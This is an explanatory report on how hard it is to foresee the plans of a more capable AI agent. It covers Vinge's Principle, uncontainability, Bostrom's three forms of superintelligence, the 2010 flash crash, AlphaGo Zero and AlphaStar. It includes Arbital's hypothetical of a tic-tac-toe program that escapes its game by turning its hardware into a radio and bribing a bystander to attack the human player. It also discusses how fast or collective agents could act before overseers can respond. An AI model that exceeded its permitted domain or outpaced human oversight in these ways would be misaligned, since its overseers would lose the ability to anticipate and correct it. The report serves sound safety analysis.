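# Uneven AI abilities and which kinds of superiority make an agent's plans hard to foresee

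## Predicting an agent that is better than you, and three ways to be better

Strategic unpredictability is an observer's inability to foresee the plan an agent will use to reach its goal, even when the observer knows the goal or can guess the outcome. The observer may be a person or a group, such as a chess player facing a stronger opponent, a regulator, or the engineers who built the agent. Most writing on the subject comes from AI safety, where researchers want to know how much of a machine's behavior people could foresee if it were more capable than they are.

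Novelists met this problem earlier, because an author cannot write out the thoughts of a character cleverer than the author. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, attempted something close to a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* opens with Vinge's memory of that letter. Arbital was an online reference work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend. Several of the field's terms for the problem come from Arbital's entries, many of which the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote.

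### Deep Blue and its programmers

In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. A spectator who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could have played those moves against Kasparov and done just as well. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot predict its every move. That includes its programmers, who could not have beaten Kasparov themselves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives the general rule that, in domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one.

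Deep Blue's programmers still knew how it chose its moves. It searched through possible continuations, scored the resulting positions and moved towards those that scored well for its side, so they could expect it to win games without knowing which moves it would make.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) turned the argument into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which by definition is smarter than any person. The result is narrower than the title suggests, because Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions precisely and consistently, and he grants that better-than-random prediction remains possible.

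Chess experts can still partly foresee the moves of a program that plays much better than they do. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that experts can make sense of most moves by AlphaZero, a later and much stronger program than Deep Blue. They can list the pros and cons that make a move a leading candidate, even if they cannot say why the program preferred it to another. Few moves baffle them, and many of those become clear once the expert has played out a few variations. Understanding a move afterwards is easier than predicting it, but an expert who can pick out the leading candidates has narrowed the likely moves to a short list.

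A reader of Arbital's entry on the principle raised a different doubt. Given enough time, anyone could work through all of Deep Blue's computations with pen and paper and predict its exact moves, so in what sense is Deep Blue more intelligent and not just faster? The point is sound, but the work would be very slow. According to Foo (2014), in the radio feature *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, the machine could calculate 200 million moves a second. At one move a second, without sleep, a person would need more than six years to retrace one second of its search, and over a thousand years to retrace three minutes. Vinge's Principle therefore applies to Deep Blue only if the prediction must be made during the game.

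### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) describes a weak chess player watching Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster, Mr G. The weak player can guess either man's next move only by picking whatever looks best to a weak player, so the guess for any given position is the same whoever is to move. But believing that Kasparov is the better player still means predicting that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions that count as wins for him, and a draw or a loss would be evidence against that belief.

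The essay's everyday example is a ride to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict any of the turns but can predict the destination before getting into the car. This requires knowing that the driver wants to get there in time for the flight, knows the streets and can plan well enough to manage it.

Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for this state of mind, in which we are less sure of a smarter agent's exact actions but more sure of the outcome they lead to. The same entry uses a thought experiment to distinguish it from plain ignorance.

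An observer playing chess against Deep Blue writes down a probability for every legal move before each of Deep Blue's turns. Even an observer who is hopeless at chess can give well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a five per cent chance happen five per cent of the time. With twenty legal moves, for example, the observer can assign five per cent to each. A second opponent, RandomBlue, has no chess knowledge of its own. On each turn, it picks a move at random using the probabilities the observer would give Deep Blue in that position. The observer therefore has the same expectations about either machine's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

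Then the machine makes a move that the observer thought unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two serious moves, x and z. Move x looks solid, and would give the machine a 60 per cent chance of winning if a strong player took over afterwards. Move z looks like a blunder that would give it a 25 per cent chance, but the observer thinks there is a one in ten chance that z contains a strong idea and would give it 75 per cent. The average for z is therefore 30 per cent. Deep Blue can calculate whether the idea is there and will play z only if it is, so the observer gives z a probability of 10 per cent and x a probability of 90 per cent. RandomBlue chooses between the moves at random, using the same probabilities.

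- If Deep Blue plays z, the observer learns that the hidden idea exists. The machine's estimated chances rise from 61.5 per cent before the move to 75 per cent after it.
- If RandomBlue plays z, the observer learns only where the die landed. The machine's estimated chances fall from 57 per cent to 30.

So the same unlikely move is a bad sign from one opponent and a good sign from the other. In Arbital's notation, Deep Blue plays move z when EU[z], its estimate of the move's expected value, exceeds EU[y] for every other move y. Deep Blue could have chosen z over a particular move x because x was worse than the observer had thought. But it chose z over every other move, so z was probably better than the observer had thought.

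An observer with unlimited computing power could never be in this position. The rules of chess determine what follows from every move, so such an observer would know the value of z in advance and could calculate the probability of each result from the probabilities of the moves. Real observers know the rules but not everything that follows from them. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that a stronger player knows more truths about the space of possible games, and that a surprising move from that player reveals one of them.

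Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) described a forerunner of RandomBlue, a player that drew its moves from Yudkowsky's own guesses about Kasparov's. One reader noted that an opponent who moves entirely at random also combines unpredictable moves with a predictable result, since it will lose. The combination alone is therefore no sign of intelligence, and the observer also has to consider which way their forecast shifts after a surprise. Another reader proposed a version that would draw on Kasparov's probabilities for his own moves, and expected it to be very strong. RandomBlue's strength thus depends on whose guesses it uses. It would play almost at random with a beginner's guesses and perfectly with those of somebody who had solved chess. The gap between Deep Blue and RandomBlue roughly measures what the observer cannot see.

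In the real match, Deep Blue once behaved something like RandomBlue. Near the end of the first game, which Kasparov was winning, it rejected a move that would have prolonged the game and played a very bad one. Murray Campbell, one of its engineers, told Foo that a bug had made it play a random move, and that he had heard Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind it. In the second game, Kasparov resigned a position he could have drawn. Campbell's theory is that Kasparov overestimated the machine and thought it could not make a mistake that would allow a draw, though Campbell adds that nobody will know unless Kasparov says so.

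Kasparov finds the story about the bug ridiculous, according to his aide Mig Greengard, who spoke with his authority. In Greengard's version, the shock came in the second game, when the computer ignored a trap and played a very strong move that Kasparov had not expected from a machine. After that he gave it the benefit of the doubt. The bug may therefore have had no effect, but in both accounts Kasparov missed the draw because he did not think this opponent made such errors and so did not look for one. A surprising move is bad news only if the agent is as good as the observer believes.

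In chess, we also know the agent's goal, which may be the hardest thing to find out in other settings. Vinge was pessimistic about the general case. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he described science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate past the arrival of superhuman minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom disagreed in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998). He argued that people will create the first superintelligences and can influence their values, and that advanced technology will let the superintelligences shape the world to fit those values. Anyone who knew the values would therefore know roughly where the world was heading. Bostrom conceded that a serious mistake by the creators could produce values they never intended, and the forecast would then fail.

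An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can still infer a little about the agent. Arbital gives the example of people finding a huge alien machine. They could recognise its superconducting cables as an efficient way to move energy, and infer that its designer was capable, without knowing what the energy was for.

But predicting the outcome is of limited use to someone who wants to prevent it. For example, a beginner playing Deep Blue can be certain it will win and still not know which piece to defend.

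### Domains with room for surprise

How much an agent can surprise an observer depends on the domain. An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain when the observer cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind, usually because the agent is more intelligent. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that an agent less competent than people overall may still surprise them by searching a part of the strategy space that they handle badly.

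Tic-tac-toe is the limiting case, because a superintelligence can't play it better than a person who has learnt the basic strategies. Such a person can play perfectly, and two perfect players always draw. Nor could the superintelligence surprise its opponent with a move they had been unable to consider.

Most domains are not like that. A domain is rich relative to an observer if its strategies are too numerous and too irregularly arranged for the observer to find all the best ones, and if the observer's knowledge of how the domain works does not rule out surprising ways to succeed. The second condition can fail even when the first holds. For example, there are a great many chemical reactions, but chemists understand the rules well enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. This example comes from the companion entry *strong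 uncontainability*.

Chess within its rules is already too large for a person to search. A physical game of chess has even more possibilities, since a player might bribe the referee, drug the opponent or move a piece while nobody is looking. Even tic-tac-toe has possibilities outside its rules. Arbital gives a deliberately silly example, which nobody expects of a real program, in which a tic-tac-toe program switches its transistors so that they act as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player. A closed game stays closed only as long as the agent can affect nothing outside it, and every computer is a physical object in a complicated world.

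An agent has a stronger property, strong uncontainability, when its strategies rely on facts the observer doesn't know, so that the observer would not expect them to work even after seeing them. Someone from the tenth century who saw the blueprint of an air conditioner, for example, would not expect the device to cool air. No agent can be strongly uncontainable in every domain, because none can be in formal tic-tac-toe. The same agent may be far beyond an observer in one domain and easy to follow in another, so it is a mistake to ask whether an agent is unpredictable without specifying the observer and the domain.

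### Three forms of superintelligence

This report has so far treated being "smarter" as a single quantity. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "superintelligence" for intellects that far outperform the best current human minds across a wide range of very general cognitive tasks. Because systems with quite different strengths could all fit that description, his third chapter distinguishes three forms of superintelligence.

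A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across very general domains. Firms and scientific communities also combine many intellects, but Bostrom sets the threshold well above them, and a world population 50% larger would still fall far short of it.

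A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom says its intelligence would be at least as far above human intelligence as human intelligence is above that of chimpanzees, dolphins or elephants. Vinge had made part of this distinction between speed and quality two decades earlier. He called fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it was the important kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life.

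*Superintelligence 5* (2014), the notes for a session of an online reading group on the book, compares the three forms to ways of being a better baker. One can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. The notes question whether the collective form belongs on the list, since having more workers seems to be a means of becoming faster or better, not a third way of being good. A group needs a task it can split into parallel parts, loses some effort to communication, and can't produce a single item as quickly as one fast worker. Ten people looking for a fact on the internet find it only a little sooner than one person does, while one person working ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time. This suggests a comparable speed superintelligence could do anything a collective one could.

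The notes discuss one counterexample, the variety of knowledge and approach that a group brings, and the reply that a single fast system could vary its approach from one hour to the next. It could in principle, but it might not, and Bostrom lists tasks that call for many perspectives and skills among those at which the collective form excels. Either way, the distinction matters to an observer, because following one very fast mind is a different job from following a million slow ones.

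Bostrom compares the three forms by their direct reach, which is what a form can do itself, and their indirect reach, which is what it can do by first building another form. He holds that their indirect reaches are equal, since any of the three could in time develop the technology to create the others. Present-day humanity has the same indirect reach if it will eventually build some kind of superintelligence, although it would take longer than any of the three.

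Bostrom finds no definite ranking of the three forms' direct reaches, which depend on factors such as how fast the fast mind is and how large the collective is. Other things being equal, a speed superintelligence does best at long chains of sequential steps, and a collective one at work that divides into parts. He thinks quality superintelligence is in a vague sense the most capable, because some problems have so many interlocking parts that nobody can solve and check them one piece at a time. He suggests, without arguing for it at length, that some kinds of strategic thinking may be among these problems, which would make quality the form that matters most for foreseeing plans.

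An agent can start at once on a plan within its direct reach, but if a plan first requires a new kind of mind, the agent has to build one, which takes time and which somebody might notice.

Real systems need not fit a single form or be good at everything. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page of the same If Anyone Builds It supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage over people. Stockfish, a current chess engine, can misjudge blocked positions that a beginner can see are drawn, but it still beats every human player, as *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes. AI researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. Bostrom's list also doesn't separately include breadth of knowledge, which means knowing more fields than any one person can. Breadth is hard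 to leave out because strong uncontainability depends on facts that the observer lacks.

### Four requirements for foresight

Vinge's Principle establishes that an observer will fail to predict a better agent exactly, but it doesn't specify what the observer is missing. In Arbital's entry on uncontainability, Yudkowsky describes an agent that wins by using options that people "didn't imagine, couldn't invent, and wouldn't understand" even if they glimpsed them in advance. This description covers at least two failures, since people may never think of a plan, or may see it and not realize that it would work. The pen-and-paper prediction of Deep Blue fails for a different reason, which is that it would take a thousand years too long. In the second game of the 1997 match, a wrong belief about what the opponent could do decided the result.

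To foresee a plan, an observer must think of it, recognise that it would work, do both before the agent carries it out, and know that the agent can carry it out. This list of requirements is this report's own, not Yudkowsky's. Each requirement can fail while the other three hold, and ordinary life has examples of each failure.

Parents put the biscuits on the top shelf of the kitchen. Their four-year-old pulls out the drawers underneath, each a little less far than the one below, and climbs them like stairs. The parents knew that the child could climb, had all week to think, and would have seen at once that the drawers could be used as stairs if someone had suggested it, but they never conceived of the plan.

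A prediction can also fail because the predictor doesn't recognize that a plan would work. Suppose a gardener has an apple tree in blossom and a frost is on the way. Her neighbor wonders whether she will leave the sprinkler running on it overnight, but dismisses the idea because he thinks soaking a tree is the surest way to freeze it. She does leave it running, and the blossom survives, because water gives off heat as it freezes and a steady supply can keep the buds close to freezing point while the air gets colder. The neighbor had thought of the plan, had all afternoon to consider it, and could see the hose, but he didn't know the physics that made it work.

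A person can fail to predict an opponent's plan only because she lacks time. Suppose a blitz chess player has ten seconds to think and loses to a three-move combination. The next day, she finds the combination without help in about two minutes. She already knew that her opponent was capable of it, and she could understand the whole idea.

In another example, a couple on holiday are haggling over a carpet. They discuss the most they would pay in Dutch, in front of the seller, who lived in Rotterdam for ten years and understands them. They know that a seller who overhears a buyer's limit will hold out for it, and they would have gone outside to talk if they had known he spoke Dutch. Their mistake was to underestimate his abilities. If Campbell and Greengard are right, Kasparov made the opposite mistake by crediting his opponent with an ability it lacked.

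It matters which requirement fails, because the remedies differ. The parents needed a suggestion from a friend, and the chess player needed more time. The man next door had already thought of the right plan and rejected it, so he needed an explanation or a trial on one branch rather than a suggestion. The couple could have found out what they needed by asking the seller where he learnt his trade. An observer of a superior agent may lack one or more of these things. Speed, numbers, better ideas and wider knowledge are different advantages, and we need to ask which of the four requirements each one prevents an observer from meeting.

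## Speed superintelligence and the time left to respond

A fast agent may complete its plan before anyone can respond, even if a person would have understood every step. It can also use its speed to think for longer before acting, and so choose a better plan.

Suppose the agent thinks ten thousand times as fast as a person, which is Bostrom's example. While people deliberate for a week, it gets 10,000 weeks of thinking, or about 192 years. Shorter delays also add up:

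| Time that passes for the observer | Thinking time for the agent |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 1 minute | 1 week |
| 1 hour | 14 months |
| 1 day | 27 years |
| 1 week | 192 years |

The table covers thinking only. A lorry carrying the agent's supplies would go no faster than any other lorry.

### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets are a real example of software acting faster than people, and exchanges keep records that investigators can examine afterwards. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the official account, a joint report that Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*.

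At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures tied to the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and resell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts at first, then began selling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings, according to a passage of the official report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. All this trading counted as volume. If volume doubled, the fund's program would try to sell twice as many contracts, even though no new buyers had arrived.

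By 2:45:28, standing offers to buy had fallen below 1% of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no order could go through. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause had let traders supply the missing orders.

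Many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

A trader could understand all of this, since a very large seller in a thin market pushes the price down. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders behaved during the crash much as they had on the three days before. Together with the slower market makers, they never held a net position of more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb 75,000. A trader could have worked out the danger in an afternoon, but the fall took 13 minutes.

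Regulators' staff released preliminary findings on the crash on 18 May and full findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The full findings took 147 days, nearly 6,000 times as long as the 36-minute crash.

Even then, the explanation was incomplete. In April 2015, the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in Britain, with manipulating the E-mini market. It alleged that he had adapted ordinary trading software to place four to six huge sell orders at neighbouring prices, keep moving them so that other traders could see them but were unlikely to accept them, and eventually cancel nearly all of them. It also alleged that the software ran for more than two hours before the steepest fall on the day of the crash and contributed to the shortage of buyers. According to the CFTC (2016), Sarao pleaded guilty to related criminal charges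 in November 2016 and admitted manipulating the market on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash.

Nobody planned the crash as a whole, so it is better evidence about reaction times than about foreseeing plans. Sarao did have a plan, however, and it was a familiar kind of bluff. The exchange looked for misconduct within days of the crash. It told the Senate Banking Committee in May 2010 that it had reviewed a period with more than 3 million system messages and found no evidence of anything improper. The bluff was simple to explain once somebody had pointed it out, so the difficulty seems to have been finding it among so many orders.

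The five-second pause worked without anyone having to understand the crash first, because the exchange had decided in advance how far this contract's price could jump and what would happen if it jumped further. *Superintelligence 5* gives a similar example of someone stealing chewing gum from a shop owned by a large chain. An employee can react at once, but any clever planning by the company went into its procedures months or years earlier.

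A slow observer can prepare fast responses in the same way, but only for actions the observer controls. The exchange could stop E-mini trading but not the sale of shares elsewhere. A pause also would not help people outthink a very fast agent. Five seconds would give an agent at ten thousand times human speed the equivalent of almost 14 hours to plan its next move, so the pause would help only by preventing it from acting.

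### Price jumps in under a second

The flash crash was slow enough that a person with a big enough stop button could have interrupted it. *Brave new world*, Johnson and Zhao's review for the British government's Foresight project, makes this point and contrasts the crash with price jumps that end before anyone can react.

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), the physicist Neil Johnson and his co-authors searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for such jumps. They counted a jump if the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. They report 18,520 jumps, more than one per trading day. Two of their examples lasted 25 milliseconds. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to notice that her king is in checkmate, according to research they cite.

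They also argue that these jumps differ in kind from slower ones. The sizes of events lasting more than a second followed a power law, as price movements over longer periods often do, but the fit broke down when they included shorter events. The published version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), concludes that speeding up a market can produce a new kind of behaviour as people lose the ability to intervene.

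Their explanation is crowding. In their model, N traders choose among 2^(m+1) strategies that react to the last m price movements. Fast programs have little time to process information, so m is small. If m is 3, there are 16 strategies, and a thousand traders would average more than 60 to a strategy. Many of them will then buy or sell together. If m is 10, there are 2,048 strategies and such crowds are rare. Typical price swings grow in proportion to N in the crowded market, but only to the square root of N in the uncrowded one. Four times as many traders would therefore make the swings four times as large in the crowded market and twice as large in the uncrowded one.

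Later studies of the trading data cast doubt on this explanation. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) examined 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of them, a single order moved the price by at least 0.5%, and in over 40%, one order produced the whole 0.8% change. A human trader can place a single large order, so these events need not involve fast programs reacting to one another. The data recorded times only to the nearest second, which limits what they can show about millisecond events.

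Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) used finer timestamps in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, which covers 100 heavily traded stocks in 2014 and 2021. They found that the gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event started. They conclude that the main cause of these events is a brief shortage of orders, which people or programs can create by cancelling theirs, but they don't rule out other causes.

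The evidence that speed created a new kind of market behaviour is therefore weaker than the evidence that it removed any chance of human intervention. A 25-millisecond crash ends long before a person notices it, whether many programs or one large order caused it.

### What longer thinking buys

Johnson and Zhao suggest that the fastest trading programs may have to stay simple, because every extra calculation delays the trade. An agent has to divide its speed advantage between answering sooner, which helps in markets, and thinking for longer, which helps in the board game Go.

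DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero, a Go program it introduced in 2017, both with and without search. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the program's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The program can play the move with the highest probability, which is something like playing on instinct, or it can use the network to guide a search through possible continuations.

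The search consists of many short simulations. At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions it has already reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the network first gave the move and N is now the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus shrinks with each visit, so the search also tries moves it has neglected. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. After all the simulations, the program favours the move it has visited most. This can be a move that looked unpromising at first, if the network keeps rating the positions it leads to highly.

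Without search, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055. Elo measures playing strength, and a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. With search, at five seconds a move, the network's rating was 5,185. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 was rated 3,739 under the same time limit, so search took the network from well below that program to far above it. By the standard Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means the network without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search, though this extrapolates far beyond the games actually played.

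Both players had the same trained network, so the difference came from using it to look ahead. An observer with a copy of the network but no time to search would often predict the wrong move. This observer would appear to lack the program's ideas about Go, but would only be missing a few seconds of computation.

Training can substitute for some of the computation during play. In a separate match with two-hour time controls, an AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days beat the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. AlphaGo Zero used four of Google's specialised chips, while its opponent used 48. The programs also differed in design, so training does not account for the whole result.

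Search also improved the training. The network learned to predict the moves that search had chosen, so the next round of search started from better guesses. The version with the 5,185 rating played 29 million games against itself in about 40 days. A person playing one game an hour, day and night, would need 3,300 years to play that many.

Go suits this method unusually well because the rules determine the position after each move. A program planning a negotiation would have to guess how the other side would respond, and more search would not correct a wrong guess about what they wanted. The Elo comparison is also only between five seconds of search and none, so it doesn't show how much searching for longer would add.

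### AlphaStar's action limits

DeepMind had to separate speed from strategy when it built AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and professionals make more than 300 actions a minute, according to Scientific American. A program can win battles by giving orders faster than any human can, even if its overall strategy is ordinary.

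Speed was not enough to beat professionals at the original StarCraft. As of 2019, no program could do it, even though programmers had put no limit on how fast their programs could act.

DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 600 actions a minute over any five seconds, 400 over any fifteen seconds and 320 over any thirty. In December 2018, the program beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, and critics objected that it had still won through superhuman speed and precision.

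The limits allowed short bursts of faster play. A cap of 600 actions a minute over five seconds permits 50 actions, and AlphaStar could in principle make all 50 within two seconds, a rate of 1,500 a minute. Critics reported bursts at about that rate lasting fractions of a second. They also reported more than 1,000 actions a minute sustained for five seconds, which would have broken DeepMind's stated limit.

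DeepMind published a chart in which TLO appeared to act faster than AlphaStar. It later added that rapid-fire keys had inflated his count, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either human player's. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* argues that action counts are not enough for a fair comparison, which would also have to consider mouse accuracy, how many actions took place in combat, and how each side moved its view around the map.

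One online commenter noted that the players had not come away wishing they had thought of controlling their units that quickly. They already knew the tactic and could see why it worked, but nobody could carry it out by hand. To the extent that AlphaStar won this way, the players had underestimated its abilities or had no time to counter them, and its wins are poor evidence that it had better ideas. To make the contest fairer, DeepMind restricted AlphaStar's reflexes before letting it play online the following year.

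### Could a patient person follow the plan?

If an agent's only advantage is speed, it seems a patient person should be able to follow any plan it makes. By definition, the agent can do only what a human mind can do, so a person could have taken each step of its reasoning.

Reading 192 years of reasoning would take too long, but the observer may not need to. Most deliberation goes into options that the planner rejects, so a plan that took decades to find might fit on a page with the reasons for it, and could be checked in an hour. The claim that speed takes away the observer's time but leaves the plan understandable holds up well for plans built from familiar parts, like Sarao's bluff.

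But an agent that thinks for centuries may not keep the concepts it started with. Isaac Newton published his laws of motion in 1687, and 192 years later Thomas Edison was demonstrating electric lamps. Newton could not have foreseen a plan that depended on electric lighting, although the people who developed it all had ordinary human brains. He also would not have expected an electric lamp to work if someone had shown him the design without explaining the physics. On this view, an agent whose only advantage is speed could become strongly uncontainable by the end of a week.

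AlphaGo Zero is a small example of practice alone producing new ideas. It started from random play without human games to learn from, yet it rediscovered standard corner sequences and later favored variations unknown to professionals.

Newton could have learned about electricity, just as students now learn in a few years what physicists took two centuries to work out. So the claim holds if a patient person has time for a physics course and someone to teach it, but an observer trying to stop a plan this week won't have that time or a teacher.

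The objection also assumes that thinking took up most of those 192 years. Physicists had to build instruments, run experiments and persuade one another, and faster thought would not have sped up the apparatus. To a mind running at ten thousand times human speed, a twelve-hour experiment would seem to take nearly 14 years, and a colleague who answered an email within ten minutes would seem to take ten weeks.

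Readers of *Superintelligence 5* disagreed about how much this matters. One, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said the experiments had quickly become harder. The first important paper needed little more than a graphene flake with a few wires attached. Within years, researchers had to stack almost perfect layers of different materials and wire them at exact points to produce a publishable experiment. Another reader attributed the slowdown in science to poor organisation, arguing that researchers can read only a limited number of papers, so most new work goes unnoticed. A single fast mind could read everything, but that wouldn't make the experiments any easier. None of the participants had data that could distinguish between the two explanations.

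Waiting for experiments would slow an agent only where it needed new facts from the world. It would do little to slow work in pure mathematics or the search for unnoticed consequences of published results, and an agent might discover a great deal in these areas.

Other people also set the pace when the agent starts to act. If its plan requires a factory to deliver parts or a parliament to pass a law, observers have weeks or months to notice what is happening and ask what it is for. A plan that consists entirely of messages between computers could be over before observers read the first message.

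## Collective superintelligence and search by many agents

A large group can find an idea that each of its members would almost certainly miss. If each attempt finds the idea with probability p, then N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Independent attempts | If p is one in a thousand | If p is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
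| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 1% |

A group of 10,000 is almost sure to find the one-in-a-thousand idea but will probably miss the rarer one. If no member could ever have the idea, p is zero and more attempts don't help.

Having many agents search for a plan mainly makes it harder for an observer to meet the first of the four requirements for foresight, which is thinking of the plan at all. An observer who considers the problem once has a one-in-a-thousand chance of thinking of a plan that the group will almost certainly find. If shown the plan, the observer could probably see why it works, because a mind no better than theirs came up with it.

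Observers can also ask many people to list possible plans, but making as many attempts as the group does is not enough to reliably foresee the plan it uses. Suppose there are twenty workable plans, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning up in any attempt, and both sides make 1,000 attempts. The group is almost certain to find at least one workable plan, but the observers have only a 63% chance of having listed the one that the group uses.

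### Copies that think alike

These figures assume independent attempts, but copies of one AI model tend to try similar things. If 10,000 copies make only 100 different attempts between them, the chance of finding the one-in-a-thousand idea falls from 99.995% to 9.5%.

Shared blind spots set a firmer limit. Suppose a model has a 1% chance per attempt of solving each of 10% of the problems and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate is still one in a thousand, but 10,000 attempts at each problem will solve only about 10% of them, and more attempts won't solve any others.

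*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment that shows how much similarity among agents can reduce a group's performance. Nine AI agents, which are language models that can act and use tools, each chose between two services or waited. A group completed all eight available jobs if at least six agents chose service A and at least two chose service B. The experimenters gave all the agents in a group the same random number or gave each agent a different one. In two of the models, agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate either way, yet the groups did much better with different numbers. The difference in performance must therefore come from how often members of the same group made the same choice.

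This similarity can help an observer who has access to the same model, because the observer's copies will tend to find the same plans as the group's copies and miss the same ones.

### Dividing, checking and coordinating

Search by numbers works only if the task divides into parts, the group can recognise success and its members can afford to coordinate.

A weak check can accept many more bad plans than good ones. If one plan in a thousand is good, 10,000 attempts will produce about ten good plans. A judge that accepts all ten, along with 1% of the bad plans, will approve about 110 plans, about 100 of them bad. A computer can check a mathematical proof almost perfectly, but the only complete test of a plan to win an election may be to carry it out, which opponents would see.

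The work of coordinating a group can grow much faster than the group. Ten members form 45 pairs, while 10,000 form nearly 50 million. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that teams of agents used to build applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, both the total and the amount per agent went up.

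Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested which tasks benefit from a team of agents. They compared a single agent with four kinds of small team on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for 260 combinations in all. The team members worked separately, debated with one another, reported to a coordinator, or reported to a coordinator while also talking among themselves. Each team had the same tools and instructions as the single agent, and its members shared the same total computing budget.

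Teams did best at financial analysis. Single agents succeeded 34.9% of the time on average, while teams with a coordinator succeeded 63.1% of the time, a relative improvement of 80.8%. One agent could read the regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third studied the effects on operations.

Every kind of team did worse than a single agent at planning tasks from the video game Minecraft. The single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time, the best kind of team 34.6% and the worst 17%. To make a diorite wall, for instance, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. Looking up the recipe took no time and everyone could already see the inventory, so the first two agents mostly used up the team's budget on messages.

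Across all six sets of tasks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

The comparison is fair because the budgets are equal, but it doesn't test the main reason for running many agents, which is to do more work in the same time. When team members worked separately, a program joined their answers together without comparing them, so a correct answer got no preference over the wrong ones. Those teams' poor results are therefore weak evidence about how a large search with a good way to check answers would perform.

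### The Navier–Stokes effort

In September 2026, OpenAI ran a search of that kind on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. The problem is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without bound in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems and offered $1 million for a solution.

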